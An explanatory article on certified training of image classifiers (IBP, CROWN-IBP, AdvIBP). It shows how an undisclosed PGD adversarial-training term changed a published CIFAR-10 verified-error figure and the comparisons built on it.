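# PGD adversarial training inside certified training, and how it affects comparisons of results

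## What do adversarial training and certified training each optimise?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a program called a verifier can later prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's prediction. It developed alongside adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network during training and trains it on the inputs the attacks produce. Both methods address adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Adversarial training usually produces networks that withstand the attacks people try on them, but an untried attack might still succeed. A proof rules out that possibility for changes up to a stated size.

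Many published recipes for certified training also train on attacks, usually ones generated by projected gradient descent (PGD). These attacks don't prove that a network is robust, but training on them often lowers the certified error. Some papers don't disclose the attacks, so two rows of a results table may differ in more than the listed method. Readers need to know what each kind of training minimises to judge such a table.

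### The worst case inside the training loop

A classifier takes an input x and returns one score, or logit, for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L, normally the cross-entropy, averaged over labelled examples (x, y). Robust training adds an opponent who may change every coordinate of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 of the pixel range. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they run from 0.1 to 0.4. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

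min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest coordinate. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of x can cause. The outer minimisation is ordinary training applied to this loss. Adversarial and certified training both start from this problem, but the inner maximum usually takes far too much computation to find, so each method replaces it with a different quantity.

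Exact verification takes so much computation because of the activation functions. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes linear, and finding the smallest lead of the correct class over a rival is a routine linear programme. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their solver avoided splitting many of the ReLUs into their two cases, and it handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each.

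Image classifiers are much larger. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks with 8,300 to 230,000 hidden units, and their CIFAR-10 training runs took 100,000 steps of 1,600 images each. An exact method would have to solve 160 million of these maximisation problems in each run, on a network that changes after every step.

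### PGD: an estimate from below

PGD searches for a harmful perturbation by climbing the loss. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) For one image it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the box of allowed inputs, meaning all points within ε of x in every coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and keep only the signs. Move each coordinate by a fixed step η in the direction of its sign.
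3. Project: move any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and call the final point x_adv.
5. If the budget allows, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x_t), y)) ]

Adversarial training then takes an ordinary training step on x_adv instead of x. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 in a box of radius 8/255. They did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start in every epoch. The loss at x_adv, called the adversarial loss, can never exceed the worst-case loss, because the worst-case loss is the maximum over all points in the box, including x_adv.

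The gap between the loss PGD finds and the true maximum has to be estimated empirically, and the early evidence was encouraging. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Stronger PGD attacks did lower accuracy somewhat. Their MNIST network's accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell from 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start to 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% against 7 steps to 45.8% against 20.

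Gowal and colleagues then showed an example of one of the isolated points. They attacked a medium-sized network on the 1365th image of the MNIST test set, an "eight", using 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an "eight". An exhaustive search with a mixed-integer programming solver, which treats the on-off state of each ReLU as a variable, found a perturbation of the same size that makes the network classify the image as a "two".

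Plots of the loss around the image suggest two reasons why PGD missed the successful perturbation. The perturbation is in a corner of the box, and PGD bounces between the edges without settling there when its step size does not shrink enough. The gradient also points towards a different, harmless region over much of the box. PGD may well be accurate on most other images, but this one shows that surviving a strong attack does not prove robustness.

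### IBP: a bound from above

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound on it. The simplest way to compute this bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. The input bounds are x − ε and x + ε in each coordinate. Propagating them through an ordinary ReLU network takes only two rules.

An affine layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the input intervals have centre μ and radius r, the output intervals have centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are the centre minus and plus the radius. A ReLU acts on each bound separately, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

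Each rule is exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently over their intervals. IBP is imprecise because these inputs all depend on the same image, and the intervals don't capture that dependence. But it adds only about two extra passes through the network. For their small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues timed an epoch at 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that the best current methods still rely on IBP, even though its bounds are comparatively loose.

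IBP gives an interval for each logit. The worst-case logits combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bound for every other class, and their cross-entropy is the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues used a slightly tighter variant, which merges the last affine layer with the subtraction of one logit from another and bounds the margins directly. A margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival, and the network is robust at x when every margin stays positive throughout the box.

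To see why the certified loss is an upper bound, write the cross-entropy in terms of the margins mᵢ:

L = ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ)), with the sum over all rival classes i

Every term grows as its margin shrinks. Replacing each margin by a lower bound can therefore only raise the loss, and it does not matter whether any single perturbation could bring about all those lower bounds together. Putting this beside the argument for PGD gives, for each input and a fixed ε,

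adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

A matching chain holds for the error rates that papers report on a test set:

PGD error ≤ true robust error ≤ verified error

The PGD error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies either as they are or after a PGD attack. The verified error is the share that the verifier does not prove robust, and the certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had a PGD error of 2.11% and a verified error of 2.23%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the number that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation must be between 211 and 223.

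Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing an upper bound limits how large the worst-case loss can be, whereas a small lower bound is compatible with a large worst-case loss that the attack missed. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an adversarially trained network had a PGD error of 1.34%, compared with 2.11% for the IBP network, but Gowal and colleagues could not verify an error bound for it below the trivial 100% within their time limit. The adversarially trained network may have been the more robust of the two, but nobody could prove it. Making networks provably robust reduces their accuracy, and according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best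 certified models still offer a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than networks whose robustness has been tested only with attacks.

### One network worked by hand

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show all three losses. Suppose there are two classes and the margin of the correct class is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which is the same as 1.5 − |x|. Let the input be x = 0 and ε = 1, so the opponent may choose any point from −1 to 1. With only one rival class, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

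The margin is 1.5 on the unperturbed input. The true worst case is at either end of the interval, where the margin is 0.5. This is positive, so the network is robust here.

PGD finds this worst case easily. If the random start is x = 0.3 and the step is 0.5, the loss rises to the right, so the attack moves to 0.8 and then to 1.3, which the projection brings back to 1. A start to the left of zero ends at −1 with the same margin. The random start matters here because most software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, so an attack that started at exactly x = 0 would have a zero gradient and never move.

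IBP instead propagates intervals through the layers. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer has weights −1 and −1 and adds 1.5, so its output interval has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. The margin would be −0.5 only if both ReLUs output 1 at once, which the intervals allow even though x would have to be both 1 and −1.

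| Quantity | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| PGD (here also the true worst case) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP bound | −0.5 | 0.974 |

The example also shows how each loss affects the weights. If the two ReLUs have positive weights a and b, then m(x) = 1.5 − a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(−x). At x = 0 the true worst margin is 1.5 − ε·max(a, b), while the IBP margin is 1.5 − ε(a + b). An attack that ends at a positive x gives a training signal for a but not for b. The certified loss pushes both weights down at every step, as if an attacker could exploit both at once. This makes the network easier to verify, but it also shrinks weights that the network might have used to classify well.

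*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case with two inputs. An incorrect class's score is always at least 0.3 below the correct class's, but interval bounds allow it to be 0.6 above.

### The plain IBP loss and its schedule

In practice the certified loss is too harsh to use alone from the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore gave the IBP training loss as a weighted sum:

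κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

The ordinary loss is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed input. Its weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls during the run. The final value was 0 or 0.5, whichever gave the better result. (Some later papers, such as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), reverse the roles, so that κ multiplies the certified loss.) This formula contains no attack, although Zhang and colleagues noted that a published IBP result had also used a PGD term. Other methods explicitly include an attack in the loss, giving a mixed loss.

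The radius ε also increases gradually during training. It starts at 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and grows to a target value. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps before starting the increase, then spread it over the next 50,000. Their target was 10% above the radius they meant to test, so a network tested at 8/255 was trained at up to 8.8/255. Results tables often omit the training radius, which is chosen separately from the test radius.

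Increasing ε gradually matters because intervals widen quickly as they pass through a network. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the intervals' radius by 10 to 100. At full ε, an untrained network's bounds are so loose that their gradient gives little useful direction. When Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 without the schedule, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for answering "one" to every test image.

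When κ is above zero, the weighted sum used as the training loss need not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the hand-worked example, the true worst-case loss is 0.474. The training loss is 0.588 at κ = 0.5, which is above the true value, but 0.395 at κ = 0.75, which is below it. So even plain IBP training, which uses no attack, may minimise a loss that gives no guarantee by itself, and the guarantee has to come from a verifier.

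### Verifiers, and what a certificate covers

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions: a verifier is sound if the network is robust wherever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" wherever the network is robust. An incomplete verifier is fast and sound but may return "unknown". IBP is an incomplete verifier, and on the hand-worked network it returns "unknown" for an input where the network is robust.

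A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. One method is branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones and bounds each separately. In the hand-worked network, the first ReLU can be split into its two states. If it is on, x lies in [0, 1], the second ReLU outputs zero, and IBP gives a margin of at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If it is off, x lies in [−1, 0] and the same bound follows by symmetry. The margin is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof. Larger networks may need a great many splits, and Kaulen and colleagues note that hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

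For this reason, "complete" in a results table usually means "complete up to a time limit". Gowal and colleagues gave their mixed-integer solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a looser linear relaxation, and counted the image as an error if that also failed. The verified error is therefore still a valid upper bound, though perhaps a slightly high one. For one small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the solver timed out on 58 of 10,000 images, which can have raised the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points.

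The choice of verifier can matter far more than that. For an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the same authors obtained a verified error of 55.88% with IBP and 49.98% with the slower procedure, using identical weights. Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference, but with the higher error coming from the verifier that is typically much tighter. Their IBP-trained network at 8/255 had a verified error of 73.34% with IBP and 82.68% with CROWN, which bounds the output by linear functions of the input. Training against one kind of bound tends to produce a network that suits that kind of bound, so a verified error means little unless the reader knows which verifier produced it.

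A verifier works on the finished weights and does not use the training loss. Its proof covers those weights at one input and one radius, so a certificate from a sound verifier holds whether the network came from ordinary training, PGD, IBP or some mixture. Müller and colleagues rely on this. Their method, SABR, computes interval bounds over only a small part of the allowed box, so its training loss is not a sound bound on the worst case. They then certify the finished networks over the whole box with a complete verifier, which makes those certificates as valid as any others.

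Training with a certified loss also does not guarantee a certificate for any particular input. The network that classified an "eight" as a "two" had been trained with IBP at ε = 0.1, the same radius at which it failed.

Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network as an exact mathematical function, while a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding and the order of operations can change the output. They built networks that behave differently in deployment from what sound verifiers had established. This limit on what certificates cover applies equally to every row of a table of verified errors, whatever loss was used in training. An attack in the training loss changes the trained weights, so it can change how many inputs the verifier certifies, but it doesn't make those proofs less valid.

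## What changed when the PGD term was removed from a published IBP result?

In one well-documented example, an attack changed a certified figure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reported that their largest IBP network misclassified 50.51% of the unperturbed test images. Its verified error was 67.96% with the mixed-integer solver and its linear-programming fallback, and 68.44% with IBP alone. They presented this as an improvement on the 78.22% verified error that Wong and colleagues reached in 2018 with linear relaxations, and hoped later researchers would use their results as a baseline.

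The printed training loss has only an ordinary and a certified term. The appendix lists the optimiser, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the schedules for κ and ε, but it mentions training on PGD only for the adversarially trained networks used for comparison. A reader trying to reproduce the IBP network would reasonably conclude that it was trained without any attacks.

### The note under the CROWN-IBP table

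Zhang and colleagues needed the same figure as a baseline for their method, CROWN-IBP. They printed the 68.44% in parentheses and explained why in a note under the table. Citing direct communication with Gowal and colleagues, they wrote that reaching 68.44% requires an extra PGD adversarial training loss. They also gave the verified errors without that loss and asked readers to compare CROWN-IBP with one of them, 73.52%.

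| Verified error, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Mixed-integer and linear programming | IBP alone |
|---|---|---|
| With the PGD loss | 67.96% | 68.44% |
| Without the PGD loss | 72.91% | 73.52% |
| Difference | 4.95 points | 5.08 points |

The test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 5.08 points means that IBP certifies 508 more images for one network than for the other. The difference is almost the same in both columns, so the choice of verifier doesn't explain it.

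There is good reason to trust this short note, because Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth co-wrote both the original paper and the one that corrects it. Huan Zhang also did part of the CROWN-IBP work as an intern at DeepMind, where Gowal and Stanforth worked.

The note doesn't give the weight of the PGD loss, the number of attack steps or the attack radius. It also doesn't make clear whether the PGD loss was added to the ordinary loss or replaced it. Neither paper explains why the printed formula lacks the term or gives any basis for inferring the reason.

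### The same paper with a different number

Gowal and colleagues had already reported the 72.91% in an earlier version of their paper. It appears in the main results table, in the row where later versions have 67.96%.

| IBP network, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 47.91% | 50.51% |
| PGD error | 64.53% | 65.23% |
| Verified error | 72.91% | 67.96% |

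Because the numbers match to the second decimal, the figure "without PGD" very likely belongs to this earlier network, although neither set of authors says so. If so, the five points are the difference between two networks trained for two versions of a paper. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that removed only the PGD loss, because other settings may also have changed.

The description of some settings changed between versions of the paper. One version that already has the 67.96% describes training on a single GPU for 350 epochs, in batches of 50 images. In the latest version, Gowal and colleagues give 3,200 epochs in batches of 1,600, on 32 tensor processing units. The last hidden layer also goes from 200 units to 512, which raises the number of parameters from 7 million to 17 million. The standard, PGD and verified errors are identical in the two versions, so both probably describe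 the same network, and the later description is presumably the correct one.

The latest version also notes in parentheses that 350 epochs in batches of 50 reach a verified error of 71.70%, but it doesn't state whether that shorter run used the PGD loss. If it did, longer training and larger batches brought the error from 71.70% down to 67.96%, which is 3.74 of the 4.95 points, and the PGD loss may have contributed little more than one point. If it didn't, the 3.74 points combine the effects of longer training and the PGD loss. In either case, longer training may well be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it if the 68.44% really requires the PGD loss, as Zhang and colleagues wrote.

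The results at the smaller radius, 2/255, give another reason for caution. Between the same two versions, the verified error fell from 56.30% to 49.98%, and the standard error fell from 33.55% to 29.84%. The verified error fell more than it did at 8/255, but Zhang and colleagues attach no note about PGD to the 2/255 result. Either the 2/255 network also trained on attacks and nobody recorded it, or other changes to the training lowered the verified error by about six points. The second explanation seems more likely, because Zhang's group came close to the later 2/255 result when they reran IBP.

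The printed PGD error of the IBP network rose by 0.70 points, although training on PGD attacks might be expected to lower it. The test attack was probably stronger in the later version, because the adversarially trained network has the same standard error of 20.33% in both tables, but its PGD error rises from 72.02% to 75.95%. The PGD errors of the two IBP networks are therefore hard to compare.

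Gowal and colleagues filled some gaps in their description over time. The latest appendix gives the enlarged CIFAR-10 training radius, which Zhang and colleagues point out in a separate note as missing from the paper. It also gives both final κ values they tried, while the appendix of the 350-epoch version gives only 0.5. But neither the formula nor the appendix includes the PGD loss. The conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019), also gives 67.96% as the improvement on 78.22%.

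Removing the PGD term nearly eliminates IBP's lead over earlier work. The strongest competing figure in the IBP paper's table is 73.33%, from a method by Dvijotham and colleagues that trains a second network to help compute the bounds. IBP leads it by 5.37 points with the PGD term, at 67.96%, but by only 0.42 points without it, at 72.91%. If the result without the term is verified with IBP's own bound, it is 73.52%, slightly behind. The competing result used a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255, which makes verification easier, but it was not tightened with an exact solver. IBP without the PGD term was therefore roughly level with the best previous method on this benchmark, though it was much simpler.

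### How CROWN-IBP bounds the output

CROWN's linear bounds capture some of the dependence between neurons that IBP leaves out, but they take far more computation. CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the two that computes its bound in two passes.

The forward pass is ordinary IBP, which gives every neuron an interval [l, u] before its ReLU. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is already linear there. Otherwise Zhang and colleagues enclose it between two straight lines:

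s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l < 0 < u

Here z is the input to the ReLU. The slope s of the lower line is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small.

The backward pass starts from a margin and works towards the input. It replaces each neuron's ReLU with the lower line if the neuron enters the margin with a positive weight, and with the upper line if the weight is negative. Each replacement can only lower the margin. After the last replacement, the bound is a single linear function of the image. Setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller gives the minimum over the box.

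The small network from the previous section shows what this gains. Its margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and IBP gave a lower bound of −0.5. Both ReLU inputs have the interval [−1, 1], so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, and both weights are negative, so both ReLUs take that line:

m(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (−x + 1)/2 = 0.5

The two x terms cancel because the backward pass accounts for the second neuron receiving the negative of the first. The result, 0.5, is the true worst-case margin, so CROWN-IBP certifies an input that IBP could not. On a deep network, the CROWN-IBP bound usually won't be exact, because it depends on intervals that IBP computed for the inner layers.

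The method also saves time on those inner intervals. Full CROWN runs a backward pass for the neurons of every inner layer, and there may be many thousands of them. CROWN-IBP runs one only for the outputs, of which there are ten on CIFAR-10. That backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass multiplied by the number of outputs.

Zhang and colleagues do not train on this bound alone. They use a weighted average of the two margins,

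(1 − β) × IBP margin + β × CROWN-IBP margin

and compute the certified loss from the result. An average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so this part of the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. The full training loss adds the ordinary loss with weight κ, as in IBP.

At 8/255, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε increases. By the end of the increase the certified loss is plain IBP, so the tighter bound has guided only the early part of training, when IBP is loosest. The tighter bound is phased out because linear relaxations are conjectured to over-regularise the network at large radii. In one small MNIST network trained with a purely linear-relaxation method, the size of the weights in a layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly as ε rose past 0.2, and the verified error began to climb. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, β stayed at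 1 throughout.

This schedule also explains why they compare with 73.52% and not 72.91%. Their 8/255 networks end training on the IBP bound, and they use IBP to verify those networks, so the matching figure is 73.52%, which was also verified with IBP.

### How far ahead CROWN-IBP is

The best CROWN-IBP network at 8/255 has a verified error of 66.94%. That is 1.50 points lower than the published IBP result of 68.44%, which used the PGD term, and 6.58 points lower than the 73.52% for IBP without it. A reader who misses the note about the PGD term would see less than a quarter of the lead that Zhang and colleagues say their method has.

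Neither number is the best measure of what the new bound contributes, because they also trained IBP networks of their own, with the same architecture and the same training radius as the CROWN-IBP networks. They did this for three κ schedules:

| κ during training | IBP: standard error | IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: standard error | CROWN-IBP: verified error | Lead in verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
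| 0 throughout | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% | 4.28 points |
| from 1 to 0.5 | 49.01% | 72.68% | 45.47% | 69.55% | 3.13 points |
| from 1 to 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 55.27% | 67.76% | 3.05 points |

CROWN-IBP is better in every row, including on standard error, with leads well above 1.50 points and well below 6.58. All three IBP reruns also beat the 73.52% baseline recommended in the note, the best of them by 2.71 points. So 2.71 of the 6.58 points come from the improvement in plain IBP when Zhang and colleagues reran it, and the other 3.87 are the gap between their best IBP network and their best CROWN-IBP network.

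CROWN-IBP's advantage over plain IBP also holds across networks. The CROWN-IBP paper repeated the comparison on a range of small and medium-sized architectures, increasing ε over 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, and compared the best, median and worst verified errors. CROWN-IBP did consistently better, while IBP with κ = 0 failed to converge reliably on all the architectures when ε rose quickly. These comparisons don't use the 68.44% figure, so they support CROWN-IBP over plain IBP regardless of what one thinks of the note.

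The reruns also check the note. If the printed two-term loss is the full recipe for most of the published IBP results but one result needed something extra, another group using only that loss should be able to match most of the results but not that one. The next table compares the published IBP-verified errors with the best of the three reruns in each setting.

| Setting | Published by Gowal and colleagues | Best rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Rerun minus published |
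|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.75% | −0.17 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.75% | +0.22 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.47% | +0.26 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.80% | −0.21 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 55.19% | −0.69 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 70.81% | +2.37 points |

The reruns match or nearly match the published figures everywhere except at 8/255. The MNIST rows are weak evidence because their errors are so small that a two-point gap would be enormous. The 2/255 row is stronger evidence because its errors are similar in size to those at 8/255, and the rerun did slightly better than the published result. This pattern would be expected if only the 8/255 network had an additional PGD loss, but training length or batch size could also explain the difference.

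The table also gives a second estimate of how much the PGD loss helped. The published network's verified error is 2.37 points lower than the best rerun's, about half of the 5.08-point difference in the note. However, that rerun has a standard error of 58.43%, far above the published network's 50.51%. The rerun with the closest standard error, 49.01%, has a verified error of 72.68%, which is 4.24 points higher than the published network's. Whichever rerun is used, I think the PGD loss probably helped by a few points, but no one has published the controlled run needed to measure the gain.

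The comparison with CROWN-IBP also depends on standard error. The published IBP network, trained with PGD, has 50.51% standard error and 68.44% verified error, and none of the three CROWN-IBP networks is better on both. The one with 66.94% verified error has a standard error 3.51 points higher, and the one with 45.47% standard error has a verified error 1.11 points higher. Linear interpolation between these two CROWN-IBP networks gives 68.01% verified error at the published network's standard error, which is 0.43 points below the published network's verified error. In this one example, IBP with PGD nearly matches CROWN-IBP.

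The comparison changes if the baseline is the network trained without PGD. Assuming this is the network from the earlier version, its standard error is 47.91% and its verified error is 73.52%. The CROWN-IBP network's errors are 45.47% and 69.55%, which are lower by 2.44 and 3.97 points. Zhang and colleagues claim improvements on both errors only for matched κ schedules, and their reruns support that claim. Extending the claim to the published IBP result requires the note.

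### The figure without its note

The 68.44% result also appears without the note on the front page of the released code, Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, which offers trained networks for both methods. The IBP network for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 49.49% and a verified accuracy of 31.56%. These correspond to error rates of 50.51% and 68.44%, so this is almost certainly the network that needed the PGD loss. The page lists it under "IBP models" and does not give its training loss.

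The CROWN-IBP network for the same radius has a clean accuracy of 47.14% and a verified accuracy of 33.30% (a verified error of 66.70%). Its clean and verified errors are both slightly lower than those of the 66.94% network in the paper. Google DeepMind specifies the verifier (IBP for both networks) and the attack used for testing (PGD with 20 steps). Anyone who copies the two rows into a new results table will therefore show matching verifiers and a CROWN-IBP lead of 1.74 points, with no sign that the IBP network was also trained on attacks.

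## How is an attack loss added to a certified loss?

Gowal and colleagues don't give a formula for combining their attack loss with the IBP loss, but the papers introducing several later methods do. These methods compute both losses for each training image but differ in how they use them to compute a single weight update.

The simplest way is a weighted sum:

κ₁ × adversarial loss + κ₂ × certified loss

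This is the printed IBP loss with the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one. Fan and Li (2021) give a reason for the swap in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*. The unperturbed image is one of the points in the box, so the ordinary loss is also a lower bound on the worst-case loss. But the bound is loose (0.201 on the hand-worked network, where the worst-case loss is 0.474), and lowering it does not directly make the network more robust.

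### AdvIBP: two losses, two gradients

Fan and Li reject a weighted sum with fixed coefficients. They argue that it makes sense only if the two losses don't compete, which is rarely true. For example, larger network weights may help a network classify attacked images but widen its intervals. Their method, AdvIBP, treats the losses as separate objectives, computing a gradient for each (g_adv and g_IBP) and choosing how to combine them as training proceeds. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is single-step PGD, as its attack, starting from a random point.

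If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, a small step can lower both losses. AdvIBP then uses the direction that bisects the angle between the gradients:

γ × (g_adv/‖g_adv‖ + g_IBP/‖g_IBP‖)

The factor γ makes the length of the result equal to the average of the two gradients' projections onto that direction.

In the hand-worked network, suppose the two ReLUs have weights a = b = 1 and the attack has ended at x = 1. The adversarial gradient with respect to (a, b) is then (0.378, 0), and the certified gradient is (0.622, 0.622). A plain sum gives (1.000, 0.622), while AdvIBP's rule gives (0.537, 0.222). AdvIBP changes b less relative to a because it scales both gradients to the same length before adding them. This prevents the certified loss from dominating merely because its gradient is longer.

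If the dot product is zero or negative, the bisecting direction improves neither loss much. AdvIBP then gives one loss priority and removes the part of its gradient that conflicts with the other. When the adversarial loss has priority, the result is

g_adv − (g_adv · g_IBP / ‖g_IBP‖²) g_IBP

This vector is perpendicular to g_IBP, so a small step lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the certified loss roughly unchanged.

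The choice of priority depends on the strength of the attack, which Fan and Li measure with a quantity from earlier work on adversarial training:

c = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x_adv − x) · ∇ₓL

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x_adv. A smaller c means a stronger attack, and c is zero when every coordinate has moved as far as it can in the direction of its gradient. On the hand-worked network, an attack that stops at x = 0.8 has c = 0.066, and one that reaches x = 1 has c = 0. Training prioritizes the adversarial loss if c is below a threshold and the certified loss otherwise. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the emphasis moves from the adversarial loss to the certified loss. A low c can still be misleading, because an attack stuck at a harmless local maximum also has c = 0.

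In AdvIBP, Fan and Li also avoid a statistical bias by computing the weights of the two gradients from moving averages of past gradients. If the weights depended on the current batch of images, the weighted gradient would not average out to the right value over many batches.

Fan and Li's convergence theorems are of limited help. When the gradients agree, the theorem guarantees only that the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss falls to a level that depends on how good the attacks are. It also assumes that the loss is smooth and locally strongly concave in the input. When the gradients conflict and the attack is weak, the bound contains a sum that grows with the number of training steps, and Fan and Li acknowledge that the certified loss may not converge.

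### What AdvIBP achieved

On CIFAR-10, Fan and Li train for about 400 epochs on the ordinary loss and 400 on the adversarial loss, then raise the radius to 1.1 times the test radius over 1,000 epochs. After 3,200 epochs, they freeze the first layer, attack its output instead of the image, and train the remaining layers for another 3,200 epochs. They repeat this layer by layer. Training the largest CIFAR-10 network took about six days on four GPUs.

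| CIFAR-10, largest network | CROWN-IBP: standard error | CROWN-IBP: verified error | AdvIBP: standard error | AdvIBP: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | 28.48% | 46.03% | 40.61% | 51.66% |
| ε = 8/255 | 54.02% | 66.94% | 52.86% | 66.57% |
| ε = 16/255 | 66.06% | 76.80% | 64.40% | 76.05% |

The verifier is IBP, except for the CROWN-IBP figure at 2/255, which comes from the tighter CROWN. AdvIBP is slightly better than CROWN-IBP at the two larger radii and much worse at 2/255. The different verifier can't explain the whole gap at 2/255, because AdvIBP's standard error there is also 12 points higher. Fan and Li suspect that minimising the IBP loss at a small radius limits what the network can learn. A comparison on seven smaller architectures is better evidence for AdvIBP at 8/255, because it had the lower verified error on all seven, with a median of 69.36% against 71.32%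 for CROWN-IBP.

For plain IBP at 8/255, Fan and Li list 70.81%, which comes from a rerun by Zhang and colleagues. AdvIBP leads this result by 4.24 points. Its lead would be 1.87 points over the published result of 68.44%, which came from training that also used a PGD loss.

They also trained with a plain weighted sum, with both weights set to 1. At 8/255, the largest network's verified error was 73.78% with the sum and 66.57% with AdvIBP. But they tried only this pair of weights, so the 7.21-point gap may be due as much to a poorly tuned sum as to AdvIBP's way of combining gradients.

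### Three losses with one dial

De Palma and colleagues went back to simple combinations and tuned them. They proposed that a good training loss should have a single parameter that can move it all the way from the adversarial loss to the certified loss. In their definition, a family of losses L_α is expressive if it meets these conditions:

- For every α from 0 to 1, L_α lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss.
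- L_α is continuous in α and increases with it.
- L₀ is the adversarial loss, and L₁ is the certified loss.

They gave three examples, all with IBP bounds. Write L_adv for the adversarial loss, L_cert for the certified loss, m_adv for the margins at the attacked input, and m_IBP for IBP's lower bounds on the margins. With L(m) as the cross-entropy in terms of the margins, the losses are:

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_cert

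CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP )

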